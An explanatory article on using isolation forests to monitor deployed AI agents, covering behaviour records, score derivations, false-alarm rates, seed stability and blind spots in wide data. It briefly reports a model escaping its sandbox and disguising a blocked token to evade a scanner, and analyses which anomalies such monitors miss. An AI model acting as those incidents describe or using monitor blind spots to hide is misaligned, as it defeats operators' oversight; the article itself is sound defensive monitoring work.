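# Isolation forests for monitoring deployed AI models: anomaly scores, severity classes, false alarms and drift

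## What the monitor watches and what its terms mean

An isolation forest is a method for finding unusual rows in a table of numbers. It splits the table at random, repeatedly, and gives a high score to any row that only a few splits separate from the rest. It is a form of anomaly detection, which banks use to look for fraud and network engineers use to look for intruders. Companies that run AI models can apply an isolation forest to their logs to find the stretches of activity that differ most from the rest, so that people can read those first.

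The method suits agents best because they take separate actions that can be counted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages to other agents. A chatbot that only answers questions provides less to measure, mostly the length of its answers and the number of its refusals.

### From log lines to one row per session

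An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and outputs a request for a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. Logging software can write a line for each pass through the loop. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording software activity, now covers this loop. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out how to record agent calls, and OpenTelemetry also has standard fields for the tool's name and the number of input and output tokens (words or pieces of words).

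Monitors turn such lines into numbers mostly by counting. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for systems in which several agents work together. Its logger recognises a fixed list of events: the application starts or ends, an agent starts or finishes, the model is called, or an agent uses a tool. For every agent run, the monitor computes quantities such as the running time, the number of tokens and the number of tools used. It also looks for anomalies in the meaning of the model's text, which counts leave out, by converting the text into vectors (lists of numbers that represent its meaning).

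Some operators cannot see the text. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out that prompts and internal reasoning are often confidential, and they designed their detector to work without them. A gateway between the agent and its tools records each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, which is enough to count tool calls and errors. The operator can get the number of files changed or hosts contacted (a host is any machine that the agent reaches over a network) from the environment in which the agent runs. Refusals are harder to count, because the operator needs a rule or classifier to identify them in the text.

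The operator must also decide what each behaviour record covers. A behaviour record is a row of numbers that summarises one unit of a deployed model's activity. For an agent, the natural unit is the session, which runs from the user's request to the end of the work. Whoever runs the whole product can group activity into sessions, but a company that only supplies the model often cannot. For example, Anthropic can follow entire sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but it cannot reliably group the separate requests that customers' agents send to its public API, so it had to study tool calls there one at a time.

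A row of totals also omits the order of events. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinic's triage agent that normally looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and only then calls the tool for a medical department. They class a run as abnormal if the agent calls the department's tool before the keyword tool. The totals are the same in either order, so no method that uses only the totals can tell the runs apart.

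### The running example

Suppose a company offers an agent that edits code and looks things up on the internet. The agent handles 100,000 sessions a day. Ten of those sessions deserve a person's attention, but a real operator would not know in advance which ten, or even that there are ten. For each session, the company writes a behaviour record containing twelve numbers. The service and all the values below are invented.

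| Number in the record | An ordinary session | An overnight code migration |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 14 | 2,310 |
| Different tools used | 4 | 9 |
| Failed tool calls | 1 | 188 |
| Refusals | 0 | 0 |
| Input tokens | 42,000 | 9,600,000 |
| Output tokens | 3,100 | 410,000 |
| Duration in minutes | 6 | 540 |
| Longest stretch without human input, in minutes | 2 | 515 |
| Hosts contacted | 2 | 5 |
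| Files changed | 3 | 1,240 |
| Actions blocked by the permission system | 0 | 2 |
| Interruptions by the user | 0 | 1 |

The migration would stand out in almost any anomaly detector. It is also exactly what the customer asked for.

### Unusual, harmful and urgent

A record is unusual if few other records have similar numbers. A session is harmful if it does damage or crosses a boundary set by the user or the operator. It is urgent if delaying a response makes the outcome worse. These properties often occur together in incidents that make the news, which may be why they are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

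Very long runs are unusual, but their length alone is no reason to suspect a problem. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile had passed 45 minutes by early January 2026. Anthropic interprets the longest runs as a sign of its users' most ambitious work.

The triage agent also provides an example of harm without the other two. A patient reports foot pain, and the agent sends them to the ear, nose and throat department. Liu and colleagues include this case because the tools can run in an order that the system has followed many times before, and the totals are ordinary too. The patient loses time and perhaps an appointment, but correcting the mistake the next morning would probably be enough.

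A session can be urgent without being anomalous. Anthropic found agents on its public interface that respond to fire emergencies and give out fire-safety information. In a service that does this all day, a session about a fire produces an ordinary record, and the agent may handle it well, but someone still needs help within minutes. The anomaly score won't move that session up the queue, so an operator who wants it there needs a separate rule.

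Urgency depends heavily on whether an action can be undone. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public interface, and about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The share of sessions with at least one irreversible action is likely to be higher, because a session can include dozens of actions.

An isolation forest measures only how unusual a record is, so it is useful for safety to the extent that harmful sessions also have unusual numbers. This depends on the kind of harm, as two incidents in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) illustrate. Both involve an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission to GitHub. The model spent an hour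 finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and made the submission. An hour of probing would plausibly raise the counts of failed calls and blocked actions. In the other, a scanner stopped the model from using an authentication token, and the model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran. That may take only a few extra steps, so the session's totals could look quite normal. Both readings are guesses, because OpenAI published no counts for either session.

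### Reference data, threshold and error rates

Reference data are the behaviour records on which the operator fits the forest. They represent normal operation and serve as the baseline for new records. In the example, they might be the past two weeks of records, about 1.4 million rows. Roughly 140 of those rows would belong to sessions that deserved attention, because nobody has filtered them out.

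The forest gives each new record a raw score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or above the threshold, the operator flags the record, which means sending it to a person or to some further check. Lowering the threshold flags more records, both those worth reading and those that aren't.

Two rates describe the mistakes. Here a "normal" record is one from a session that did not deserve attention, however odd its numbers.

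- False-alarm rate = flagged normal records ÷ all normal records
- Precision = flagged records that deserved attention ÷ all flagged records

Suppose the monitor flags 200 of a day's 100,000 sessions and catches eight of the ten that matter. The other 192 flags are false alarms among 99,990 normal sessions, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.19%. Precision is 8 ÷ 200, or 4%. The rates differ so much because normal sessions vastly outnumber the rest. A supplier who quotes only the false-alarm rate can make a monitor sound much better than its reviewers will find it.

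Under these definitions, the overnight migration counts as a false alarm, even though the forest correctly gave it a high score. Better random cuts would not prevent this kind of error. The operator has to choose different numbers to include in the record or compare migrations with other migrations.

### Why an unsupervised method is attractive

The obvious alternative is a supervised classifier, which learns from examples that people have labelled as good or bad. Unlike an isolation forest, it can be trained to detect harm directly, but the labels are hard to get.

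In the example, one session in 10,000 deserves attention. A team that reads 500 randomly chosen sessions a day has about a 5% chance of finding at least one on a given day, and would need around eleven years to collect 200. Researchers avoid this problem by making their own examples. Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 benign behaviours and 300 abnormal ones for each of two scenarios, a healthcare agent and a procurement agent. Nearly one in five of these behaviours is abnormal, which is convenient for comparing detectors but far higher than the rate a live service would see.

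Privacy can also prevent people from reading the data. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand, so it relied on Claude's classifications and checked them against internal data where possible. People who can read the material also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. Those warnings concerned flawed training environments, but if reviewers of agent sessions did the same, they would put wrong labels into the training data of any classifier.

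Labels also describe past failures. OpenAI says its long-running model failed in new ways that its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. A classifier trained only on past failures may miss such cases. An isolation forest does not rely on a list of known failures, so it can flag a new kind of misconduct if it produces unusual measurements.

So the forest can start work with no labels at all, which I think is its main attraction for a new service.

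 It still needs some later on, because without them nobody can tell whether the sessions it flags are the ones that matter.

### What AI developers have published

OpenAI's July 2026 account is the most detailed about monitoring a developer's own agents. After the incidents described above, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions in a session. OpenAI reasoned that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

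OpenAI tested the system by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. A grader who judged severity by possible damage might have rated it higher. The replays did not always reproduce the original misconduct, and OpenAI does not report a false-alarm rate or precision. It says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

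Anthropic described two monitoring arrangements in August 2026. In its high-risk test environments, a classifier checks in real time for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For most other internal use of its frontier agents, Anthropic relies on offline monitoring, which examines activity afterwards. An isolation forest that scores finished sessions would fit the offline role. It could hardly block actions, because the full record exists only once the session is over.

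The published system most similar to the forest is a Google Cloud product for monitoring customers' agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* says that fast statistical and "lightweight" machine-learning models first scan the session logs, pick out initial outliers and filter out ordinary traffic. A slower analysis then reads the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation, and a further layer examines individual tool calls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, the product combines statistical models with a language model that acts as judge. The saved computation alone justifies filtering first. In the running example, a fast filter that passes on 200 of 100,000 sessions leaves 99,800 that the slower analysis doesn't have to read.

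Google also assigns its findings a severity level, from low to critical, and counts each session at the highest level it reached (*Agent Platform API . projects . locations . monitoredAgents . analyzedSessions*). A separate Google Cloud field holds a confidence score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that a session contains a true anomaly. The forest's raw score has the same range but is not a probability, so 0.7 does not mean "70% likely to be a problem".

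Google does not name the algorithms in its fast layer, which may or may not include isolation forests. OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention isolation forests in their accounts, and no AI developer is known to have said publicly that it uses them on its own agents. This is weak evidence about what developers run, because they publish little about how their monitors work.

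## How an isolation forest is built and how it scores a record

The algorithm is short enough to work through by hand on a few numbers. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) contrasts it with most detectors of the time, which built a profile of normal records and then looked for records that did not fit. An isolation forest uses only random splits, with no such profile.

### Growing a tree

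The software grows every tree in the same way:

1. Draw 256 records at random from the reference data.
2. Pick one feature (one column of the table) at random.
3. Pick a split value at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature among the records in hand.
4. Send the records below the split value to the left and the others to the right.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 separately on each side. Stop when a group holds one record or only identical records, or when it lies eight splits below the top.

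*An Empirical Characterization of the Stability of Isolation Forest Results* (Azzari and Bicego, 2025) gives the standard configuration as 100 trees, 256 records per tree and a maximum depth of eight. Eight is the base-2 logarithm of 256, which is the depth of a perfectly balanced tree with 256 leaves (end points).

Suppose the 256 records for one tree include the overnight code migration from the running example, which made 2,310 tool calls, while the other sessions made between 1 and 180. If the first split uses tool calls, the split value can fall anywhere between 1 and 2,310. There is a 92% chance that it lands above 180, which isolates the migration after one split and leaves the other 255 sessions together, including an ordinary one with 14 tool calls. The migration is also extreme in tokens, duration, failed calls and files changed, so a first split on any of those would probably isolate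 it too.

Implementations differ slightly in how they choose the feature to split on. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chooses only among features that still take more than one value in the group. This matters for agent records because refusals may be zero in nearly every session, and a group can't be split on a feature that has the same value in every record.

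To score a record, the software passes it down each tree, comparing its values with the stored split values, and counts the splits it goes through. The record doesn't have to come from the subsample, but a value outside the tree's range follows the same path as the nearest extreme value.

### From path length to score

Trees with more records have longer paths, so the forest compares path lengths with c(n), the average path length in a random binary tree with n leaves. *Hybrid Isolation Forest* (2017) traces c(n) to a known result about unsuccessful searches in binary search trees, which programmers use to look up sorted values. An unsuccessful search ends at an empty leaf, much as a record's path ends at a leaf.

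The formula takes a few lines to derive. Put n records in order, and assume that a split is equally likely to fall in any of the n − 1 gaps between neighbours. Let T(n) be the expected total of all n path lengths. The first split adds one to every path and leaves two smaller trees, whose sizes can be 1 and n − 1, 2 and n − 2, and so on, all equally likely. Therefore

T(n) = n + [2/(n − 1)] × [T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n − 1)]

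Multiplying by n − 1 and subtracting the corresponding equation for n − 1 records removes the long sum. After division by n(n − 1), the result is

T(n)/n = T(n − 1)/(n − 1) + 2/n

So each additional record raises the average path length by 2/n. A single record has a path of length zero, which gives an average of 2(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). With H(m) for the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, the usual way to write this is

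c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

For 256 records, H(255) is about 6.12 and c(256) is about 10.25. Some descriptions replace H(m) with ln(m) + 0.5772, which is accurate enough for 256 records but not for tiny groups. With two records, this approximation gives c(2) = 0.15, but the true value is 1 because one split always separates them.

The value of c(n) for tiny groups matters because the software also uses c(n) to correct path lengths. The average path length of 10.25 exceeds the height limit of eight, so many ordinary records reach the limit while they still share a leaf with others. Stopping there saves computation, but it would make their paths look too short. The software therefore adds c(m) to the path length of any record in a leaf that holds m training records. If ten records share a leaf at depth eight, the path length is 8 + c(10), or about 11.9. This estimates how many splits the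 tree would have needed to isolate the record if it had kept growing.

The height limit can change the ranking of deeper records, although Zheng and colleagues argue that it does not. All records in a shared leaf get the same correction, even if one is easier to isolate than the rest. The resulting errors mostly affect ordinary records, whose exact order matters little for monitoring.

The forest then averages the path lengths over all its trees. If E[h] is that average, the raw score is

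s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n))

A record with an average path length of exactly c(n) scores 0.5, and shorter paths score higher. With 256 records per tree, average path lengths of 4, 8 and 12 give scores of about 0.76, 0.58 and 0.44. The nominal range is 0 to 1, but the highest possible score is about 0.93 because every path includes at least one split, and the lowest is about 0.29 because of the height limit and its correction.

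### Five values by hand

For data with one feature, Zheng and colleagues derived an exact formula for the expected path length, so it can be computed without growing any trees. The formula assumes that each tree uses all the records and has no height limit.

For example, five sessions might have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 failed tool calls. Each split on the path to 10 falls in one of the four gaps between these values, so the expected path length is the sum, over the gaps, of the chance that the tree cuts that gap before another cut separates it from 10. For the gap between 2 and 3, this chance depends on where the tree first cuts between 2 and 10. If that cut falls between 2 and 3, it counts towards the path to 10. If it falls between 3 and 10, it isolates 10, and the gap between 2 and 3 can no longer add to the path. The split value is uniformly random, so the chance that the first cut falls between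 2 and 3 is 1/8.

Each gap therefore contributes its width divided by the distance from the record to the gap's far end. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, interpret this ratio as the apparent size of the gap as viewed from the record, in the way that a distant building looks small. For the value 10, the sum is

1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + 7/7 = 1.34

For the value 2, the two gaps on the left contribute 1/2 + 1/1 and the two on the right contribute 1/1 + 7/8, for a total of 3.38. Since c(5) is 2.57, the scores are 2^(−1.34/2.57), or about 0.70, and 2^(−3.38/2.57), or about 0.40.

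| Value | Expected path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.28 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 3.38 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.70 |

The value 0 is not suspicious, but it scores higher than 2 because it has neighbours on only one side and so takes fewer splits to isolate. This edge effect is stronger in a larger sample. With 256 evenly spaced values and no height limit, the largest would score about 0.66 and those in the middle about 0.48, even though the data contain no anomaly. A raw score of 0.66 is therefore not enough to show that a record is anomalous.

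The one-feature formula does not extend to behaviour records, which have many features. Zheng and colleagues show this with the two-dimensional points (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5). Averaging the two one-feature results for the first point gives 492/288 splits, but the true expected path length is 491/288. The error is tiny, but it shows that averaging the one-feature results is not exact. The number of cases to consider also grows very quickly as features are added, so in practice the operator has to grow the trees and average the path lengths.

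### Why each tree gets only 256 records

Taking only 256 records out of 1.4 million saves time. It also reduces masking and swamping, two known problems that large samples make worse. *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025) describes masking as several anomalies concealing each other, and swamping as regular points being wrongly identified as anomalies.

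The five values can show masking, in which anomalies lower one another's scores. Adding a second extreme value, 11, lowers the score of 10 from 0.70 to 0.57, because the tree now needs a further split to separate 10 from 11. If 12 is added as well, the 11 in the middle of the group scores 0.50, which is lower than the 0.55 now given to the normal value 0.

Swamping arises when ordinary records lie close to an anomaly. If we add two ordinary sessions, with 5 and 7 failed calls, to the original five values, the score for the value 10 falls to 0.64 because the trees take more splits to separate it from its neighbours. As the scores of the anomaly and the ordinary records move closer together, a threshold low enough to catch the anomaly also catches more ordinary records.

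A small subsample reduces both the number of normal records near an anomaly and the number of similar anomalies grouped together. Drawing 256 records from 1.4 million keeps about one in 5,500, so any given tree omits most of the normal records around an anomaly. The effect on masking depends on the size of the group of anomalies. Suppose a customer's faulty script produced 1,400 nearly identical sessions over the two weeks, or 0.1% of the reference data. About 77% of the trees would contain none of them, 20% would contain exactly one, and fewer than 3% would contain two or more, so the sessions could hardly mask each other.

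If the script produced 14,000 such sessions, or 1% of the data, nearly three quarters of the trees would contain at least two of them. Subsampling leaves the group's share of the data unchanged, so it protects much less against large groups than against small ones. An operator might not want to call 1% of all sessions anomalous, but a fault that common could well be worth finding.

### The score in very large samples

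In *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, Pelletier (2024) studies the score that a forest approaches as the number of trees tends to infinity, and proves that, for a sample of fixed size, the method effectively detects geometrically isolated points, such as the 10 in the example.

When the sample also grows without limit, the forest instead detects the distribution's support, meaning the region in which the distribution can produce values. An operator usually wants to separate common behaviour from rare behaviour, and detecting the support doesn't do this because rare sessions also lie within it.

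The one-feature formula suggests why this happens. For a value well inside the data, the gaps on each side contribute roughly ln(n) to the expected path length, so the total is about 2 ln(n). For large n, c(n) is also about 2 ln(n), so the score tends to 0.5. If the surrounding region is ten times sparser than the rest, the path is a few splits shorter, and this difference is about the same for any sample size. But c(n) rises from 10.25 for 256 records to about 27.5 for 1.4 million, so the effect of the sparse region on the score shrinks towards zero. A value at the edge of the data has gaps on one side only, so its score tends to about 0.71 and stays higher than the scores of values well inside the data.

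A dense group of anomalies has its own interior, and the same argument applies there. Pelletier finds that the forest fails to detect such groups as the sample grows, which is the masking effect again. This appears to contradict Liu's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly detection using isolation* (2011), which includes clustered anomalies among those that isolation methods can detect. Both may be right, since a forest with small subsamples is far from Pelletier's limit. But an operator who raises the subsample size from 256 to 100,000, hoping to improve detection, would move towards that limit.

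Pelletier also finds that the method is robust to a small proportion of anomalies in the normal training data. This helps the company in the running example, which fits its forest on unfiltered records.

### Running time and memory

*Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao and Xiang, 2024), a survey of the field, lists low computation and memory use among the method's advantages. According to *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), the time needed to build a forest is proportional to the number of trees times the subsample size times the tree height. With the standard settings of 100 trees, 256 records per subsample and a tree height of 8, that is only about 205,000 steps. The number of reference records affects only the work of drawing the subsamples.

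The number of comparisons needed for scoring is at most the number of trees times the number of records times the tree height. For a day's 100,000 sessions, the example company would need at most 80 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer should manage in seconds with efficient code. Doubling the number of trees would roughly double this time, which would still be short. SNAD's *Exploring Isolation Forest*, a guide to a faster version of the implementation in the Python library scikit-learn, notes that scoring is more demanding than training, unlike in most machine-learning methods.

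A tree with 256 leaves has 255 splits, or 511 nodes, so the whole forest of 100 trees has about 51,000 nodes. Assuming a plausible 32 bytes per node, the forest would take up less than two megabytes. 100 trees fully grown on all 1.4 million records would need about 280 million nodes and nine gigabytes.

### How much the score depends on the seed

A forest's subsamples and splits depend on the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so the same record gets a slightly different score with a different seed. Averaging over many trees reduces the difference, and the practical question is whether 100 trees are enough.

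Zheng and colleagues give a bound on how fast the average settles. For M trees with n records each, the chance that the average path length misses its expected value by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2ε²M/n²)

For 100 trees, 256 records and an error of one split, the bound is 1.99, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. It would take about 121,000 trees to guarantee an error below one split with 95% confidence. The bound is loose because it allows for paths as long as n splits. With the height limit and its correction, path lengths range only from 1 to about 18.2, and the same inequality gives the same guarantee with about 550 trees.

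Measured errors are much smaller than either calculation suggests. *Isolation forests* (2021) reports an average standard error of around 1.5% of the path length for 100 trees on one dataset, Mnist. For a record with an average path of eight splits, that is 0.12 of a split, or about 0.005 in the raw score. A new seed could easily reverse the order of two records that score 0.600 and 0.605, but it should not reverse the order of two that score 0.60 and 0.70. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trees, so using 400 trees would halve it.

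How much this affects detection depends on the data. Azzari and Bicego fitted forests with the standard settings to 12 datasets, including network connections and medical records but no agent sessions. For each dataset, they compared one forest with 200 others. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal record.

| Dataset | Records | Average AUC of 200 forests | Lowest to highest | Forests significantly different from the first |
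|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 286,048 | 0.886 | 0.796–0.949 | 176 |
| Http | 567,497 | 0.999 | 0.997–1.000 | 169 |
| Mammography | 11,183 | 0.862 | 0.842–0.886 | 75 |
| Breastw | 683 | 0.986 | 0.982–0.990 | 0 |

The results for Cover are worrying because the worst forest put about one pair in five in the wrong order and the best about one in twenty, although only the random draws differed. The last column needs careful reading because a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. Most of the Http forests differ significantly from the first, yet all of them are nearly perfect, because a test on half a million records can detect very small differences. Azzari and Bicego attribute the greater stability of small datasets to the overlap between subsamples. That is probably part of the explanation, but the test's lower power on small datasets would produce the same pattern.

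They also suggest that a single bad tree can drastically change the final score, because the formula is equivalent to multiplying together a score from each tree. This seems unlikely with 100 trees. Path lengths span about 17 splits, so replacing one tree can change the average by at most 0.17 of a split and the raw score by about 1%. Still, adding the trees' scores instead of multiplying them reduced the number of significantly different forests from 180 to 150 on the Shuttle dataset and from 75 to 50 on Mammography. Growing 200, 400 or 800 trees also helped in many cases, though instability could persist on difficult datasets with many anomalies.

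Another approach, by Szalai and Horváth, replaces the random splits with a fixed calculation based on distances between records, so that only the choice of records and features in each tree remains random. In tests on ADBench, a standard collection of anomaly-detection datasets, they found accuracy comparable to the isolation forest's and significantly less variation between seeds.

Adding trees reduces the variation in scores between seeds but does not make the scores more correct. *A Mathematical Assessment of the Isolation Tree Method for Outliers Detection* (2020) proves that the forest's average converges as trees are added, but gives counterexamples in which the method remains inconclusive for detecting anomalies. An operator can remove most seed variation by growing several hundred trees, and can check the remainder by fitting a few forests with different seeds and comparing which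 sessions they flag.

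## Whether the method suits data with many features

The records in the running example have twelve features, but an operator could easily have far more. Counting the calls to each of 90 tools separately would take a record past 100 numbers. Converting a session's text into a vector can add hundreds more, and 768 is a common length for vectors from small language models. Isolation forests stay fast on such wide data, but each added feature makes it harder to find an anomaly that shows in only one feature, despite the method's reputation for handling wide data well.

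### The case for it

Liu and colleagues, who invented the isolation forest, reported in 2008 that it works well in high-dimensional problems with many irrelevant attributes. Cao and Xiang also list robustness to irrelevant features as an advantage of isolation methods in general.

One argument that isolation forests suit data with many features is that they compute no distances. Many other detectors measure how far a record lies from its neighbours, and Aggarwal's chapter *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* mentions the suggestion that almost any method based on proximity gets worse as the number of dimensions rises. This is because the distances between records become more alike. Suppose two records have d independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The squared difference in one feature has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180, so the squared distance between the records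 has a mean of d/6 and a standard deviation of √(7d/180). The standard deviation divided by the mean is 1.18/√d, which is 34% for 12 features and 4% for 768. With 768 features, nearly all records are about equally far apart. Real features overlap in what they measure, so the effect is usually weaker than this.

Isolation forests also need less data preparation than distance-based methods, because a variable's units don't affect the forest's random splits. *An Introduction to Isolation Forests*, a guide to the software package isotree, lists this insensitivity to scale as an advantage. In the running example, input tokens run to tens of thousands and failed tool calls to one or two, so a distance would depend almost entirely on tokens unless the operator rescaled the columns first.

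The forest also takes little computation. Each split uses one feature, so scoring a day's sessions would still take 80 million comparisons with 768 features. A nearest-neighbour method that compared each of the 100,000 sessions with all 1.4 million reference records would need 140 billion distances, each over twelve features. However, it can also use a sample, which makes the forest's advantage less important. With 10,000 reference records, it would need a billion distances a day, which an ordinary computer can manage.

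The forest also needs little tuning. Zheng and colleagues compare it with a detector that scores each record by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. They point out that changing k trades false alarms against misses, whereas changing the forest's settings mostly trades accuracy of approximation against computing time. That is true of the number of trees, but the subsample size also affects masking.

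### One informative feature among many

Even if these arguments hold, an isolation forest may miss the anomaly. Aggarwal's chapter illustrates the difficulty with four plots of the same data, each using a different pair of features. Point A is an outlier in one plot and point B in another, while the other two plots show no outliers. A detector has to use the right features to find either point, but an isolation forest chooses features at random.

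Suppose a session contacts 40 hosts and is ordinary in every other respect. If a tree has d features to choose from and a path has eight splits, the chance that at least one of them uses the number of hosts is

1 − (1 − 1/d)^8

The chance that this session's path through a tree includes a split on the number of hosts is about 50% with 12 features, 8% with 100 and 1% with 768. With 768 features, only about one tree in a forest of 100 would use the number of hosts to isolate this session.

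The effect on the score can be estimated with two simplifying assumptions: any split on the number of hosts isolates the session at once, and without such a split the session's path length is 11, which is typical of an ordinary record. Under these assumptions, the path ends at split k with probability (1/d)(1 − 1/d)^(k − 1), for k from 1 to 8.

| Features | Chance of testing the number of hosts | Expected path length | Raw score |
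|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 7.5 | 0.602 |
| 100 | 8% | 10.5 | 0.492 |
| 768 | 1% | 10.9 | 0.477 |
| Any number, ordinary session | – | 11 | 0.475 |

With 768 features, the session scores only 0.002 higher than an ordinary one, which is less than the usual variation between seeds. Growing more trees would not help much, because the scores of ordinary records differ from one another by far more than 0.002.

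The calculation also suggests how the inventors' favourable result can be right. The chance of isolating an anomaly quickly depends on the share of features in which it stands out. The overnight migration is extreme in at least seven of the twelve features, so a path of eight splits has a 99.9% chance of using at least one of them. If the operator widened the record to 768 features, an anomaly would have to stand out in about 64 of them to have the same 50% chance as one that stands out in a single feature of twelve. Sessions that are unusual in most features would still stand out after the record is widened, but a session with a single odd number would not, and some of the misconduct an operator most wants to catch could well look like that.

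Some irrelevant columns do more harm than others. The forest splits on a column of random noise as often as on a useful column, but a column that is zero in every record does no harm if the software skips it.

Liu and colleagues found that isolation forests are less accurate on data with many features, and that selecting features by kurtosis can greatly improve accuracy. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from a few extreme values. It is 1.8 for evenly spread values and 3 for a bell curve, but about 254 for a feature that equals 1 in one record out of 256 and 0 in the rest. Selecting for high kurtosis therefore favours features in which a few records lie far from the others.

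Selecting features by kurtosis works only if the reference data already contain some extreme values. If no past session contacted more than five hosts, the host-count column may have low kurtosis, and the test could discard the only feature that would reveal a session that contacted 40.

### Forests on language-model features

*Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) describes a test of isolation forests on data with very many features. The researchers used language models to process readings from industrial sensors and computer servers. They converted the readings at each time step into one token and ran windows of 4 to 128 steps through a model. They then reduced the model's output to 512 numbers by principal component analysis, which replaces features with weighted combinations of them,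 and fitted a forest of 100 trees.

The table gives the AUROC, called AUC in the previous section. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures for the forests are averages over window sizes, and the ranges cover the models GPT-2, Phi-3, Mistral-7B and a small version of Qwen2. The last column is for Anomaly Transformer, a neural network that the researchers trained separately on each dataset.

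| Dataset | Sensor features | Forest on raw readings | Forest on language-model features | Forest on untrained-model features | Anomaly Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSM (servers) | 25 | 0.35 | 0.52–0.66 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.79 |
| PUMP (pumping) | 44 | 0.45 | 0.67–0.74 | 0.71–0.73 | 0.80 |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 51 | 0.43 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.66–0.68 | 0.81 |
| WaDi (water distribution) | 123 | 0.27 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.43–0.45 | 0.53 |

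The language models improved on the raw readings in every case, but the results were still poor. On WaDi, a randomly chosen normal window was more likely than not to score higher than an anomalous one. Untrained models with random weights did about as well as trained ones, so the improvement seems to come mostly from how these networks mix their inputs, and little from what they learned from text. Larger models did not help. With two of the three ways of converting readings into tokens, the Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters beat versions with seven billion by 7 to 8 points out of 100.

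The test conditions put the forest at a disadvantage. Hermary and colleagues fitted it to the same data it had to score, and up to 35% of the windows were anomalous, although the method assumes that anomalies are few. Anomaly Transformer, by contrast, was trained on data without anomalies. The 512 components, which together kept about 98% of the variation, may also have hurt the forest. The first few components usually carry much more of the variation than the last, but a forest is as likely to split on the last component as on the first. Keeping fewer components might have worked better, though this is a guess.

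The features in this experiment describe sensor readings, so the results are only weak evidence about vectors made from the text of agent sessions. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a forest will work on hundreds of language-model features just because it runs on them without trouble.

### Edges, gaps and groups

Even with a single feature, the forest finds some anomalies more easily than others. Zheng and colleagues studied a lone anomaly at the edge of the data, a lone anomaly in a gap between two clusters, and a group of anomalies at the edge. Their exact formula for path length, from the previous section, clearly shows the difference between the first two.

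If 20 ordinary values are spaced one unit apart and an anomaly lies three units beyond the end, the anomaly scores 0.69 and the highest-scoring ordinary value 0.62, so the forest ranks the anomaly first. If the ordinary values instead form two clusters of ten, with the anomaly between them and three units from each, the anomaly scores 0.55, while the ordinary values at the outer ends score 0.61. The anomaly's score is lower because a tree must separate it from ordinary values on both sides. If it were ten units from each cluster, it would score 0.65 and rank first.

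Something similar could happen with agent sessions. If quick questions take a few tool calls and migrations take thousands, a session with a few hundred calls resembles neither. The forest may still give it a lower anomaly score than the longest migration.

With the same gap, a nearest-neighbour detector can find the anomaly that the forest misses, but only if k is small enough. With k = 5, the anomaly's average distance to its neighbours is 3.8, compared with 3.0 for an ordinary value at the outer end. With k = 10, the ordinary value has the larger average, 5.7 compared with 5.0, because its tenth neighbour is the anomaly itself. An operator without labels has no direct way to choose a suitable k.

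Zheng and colleagues also prove general results for large datasets. For an anomaly in a gap, the distance the forest needs grows with the square root of the number of ordinary values. For a group of n anomalies at the edge, the distance grows as n², so a group twice as large must be four times as far away. The nearest-neighbour threshold doesn't grow with n directly, but k has to be much larger than n, or the anomalies will be one another's neighbours.

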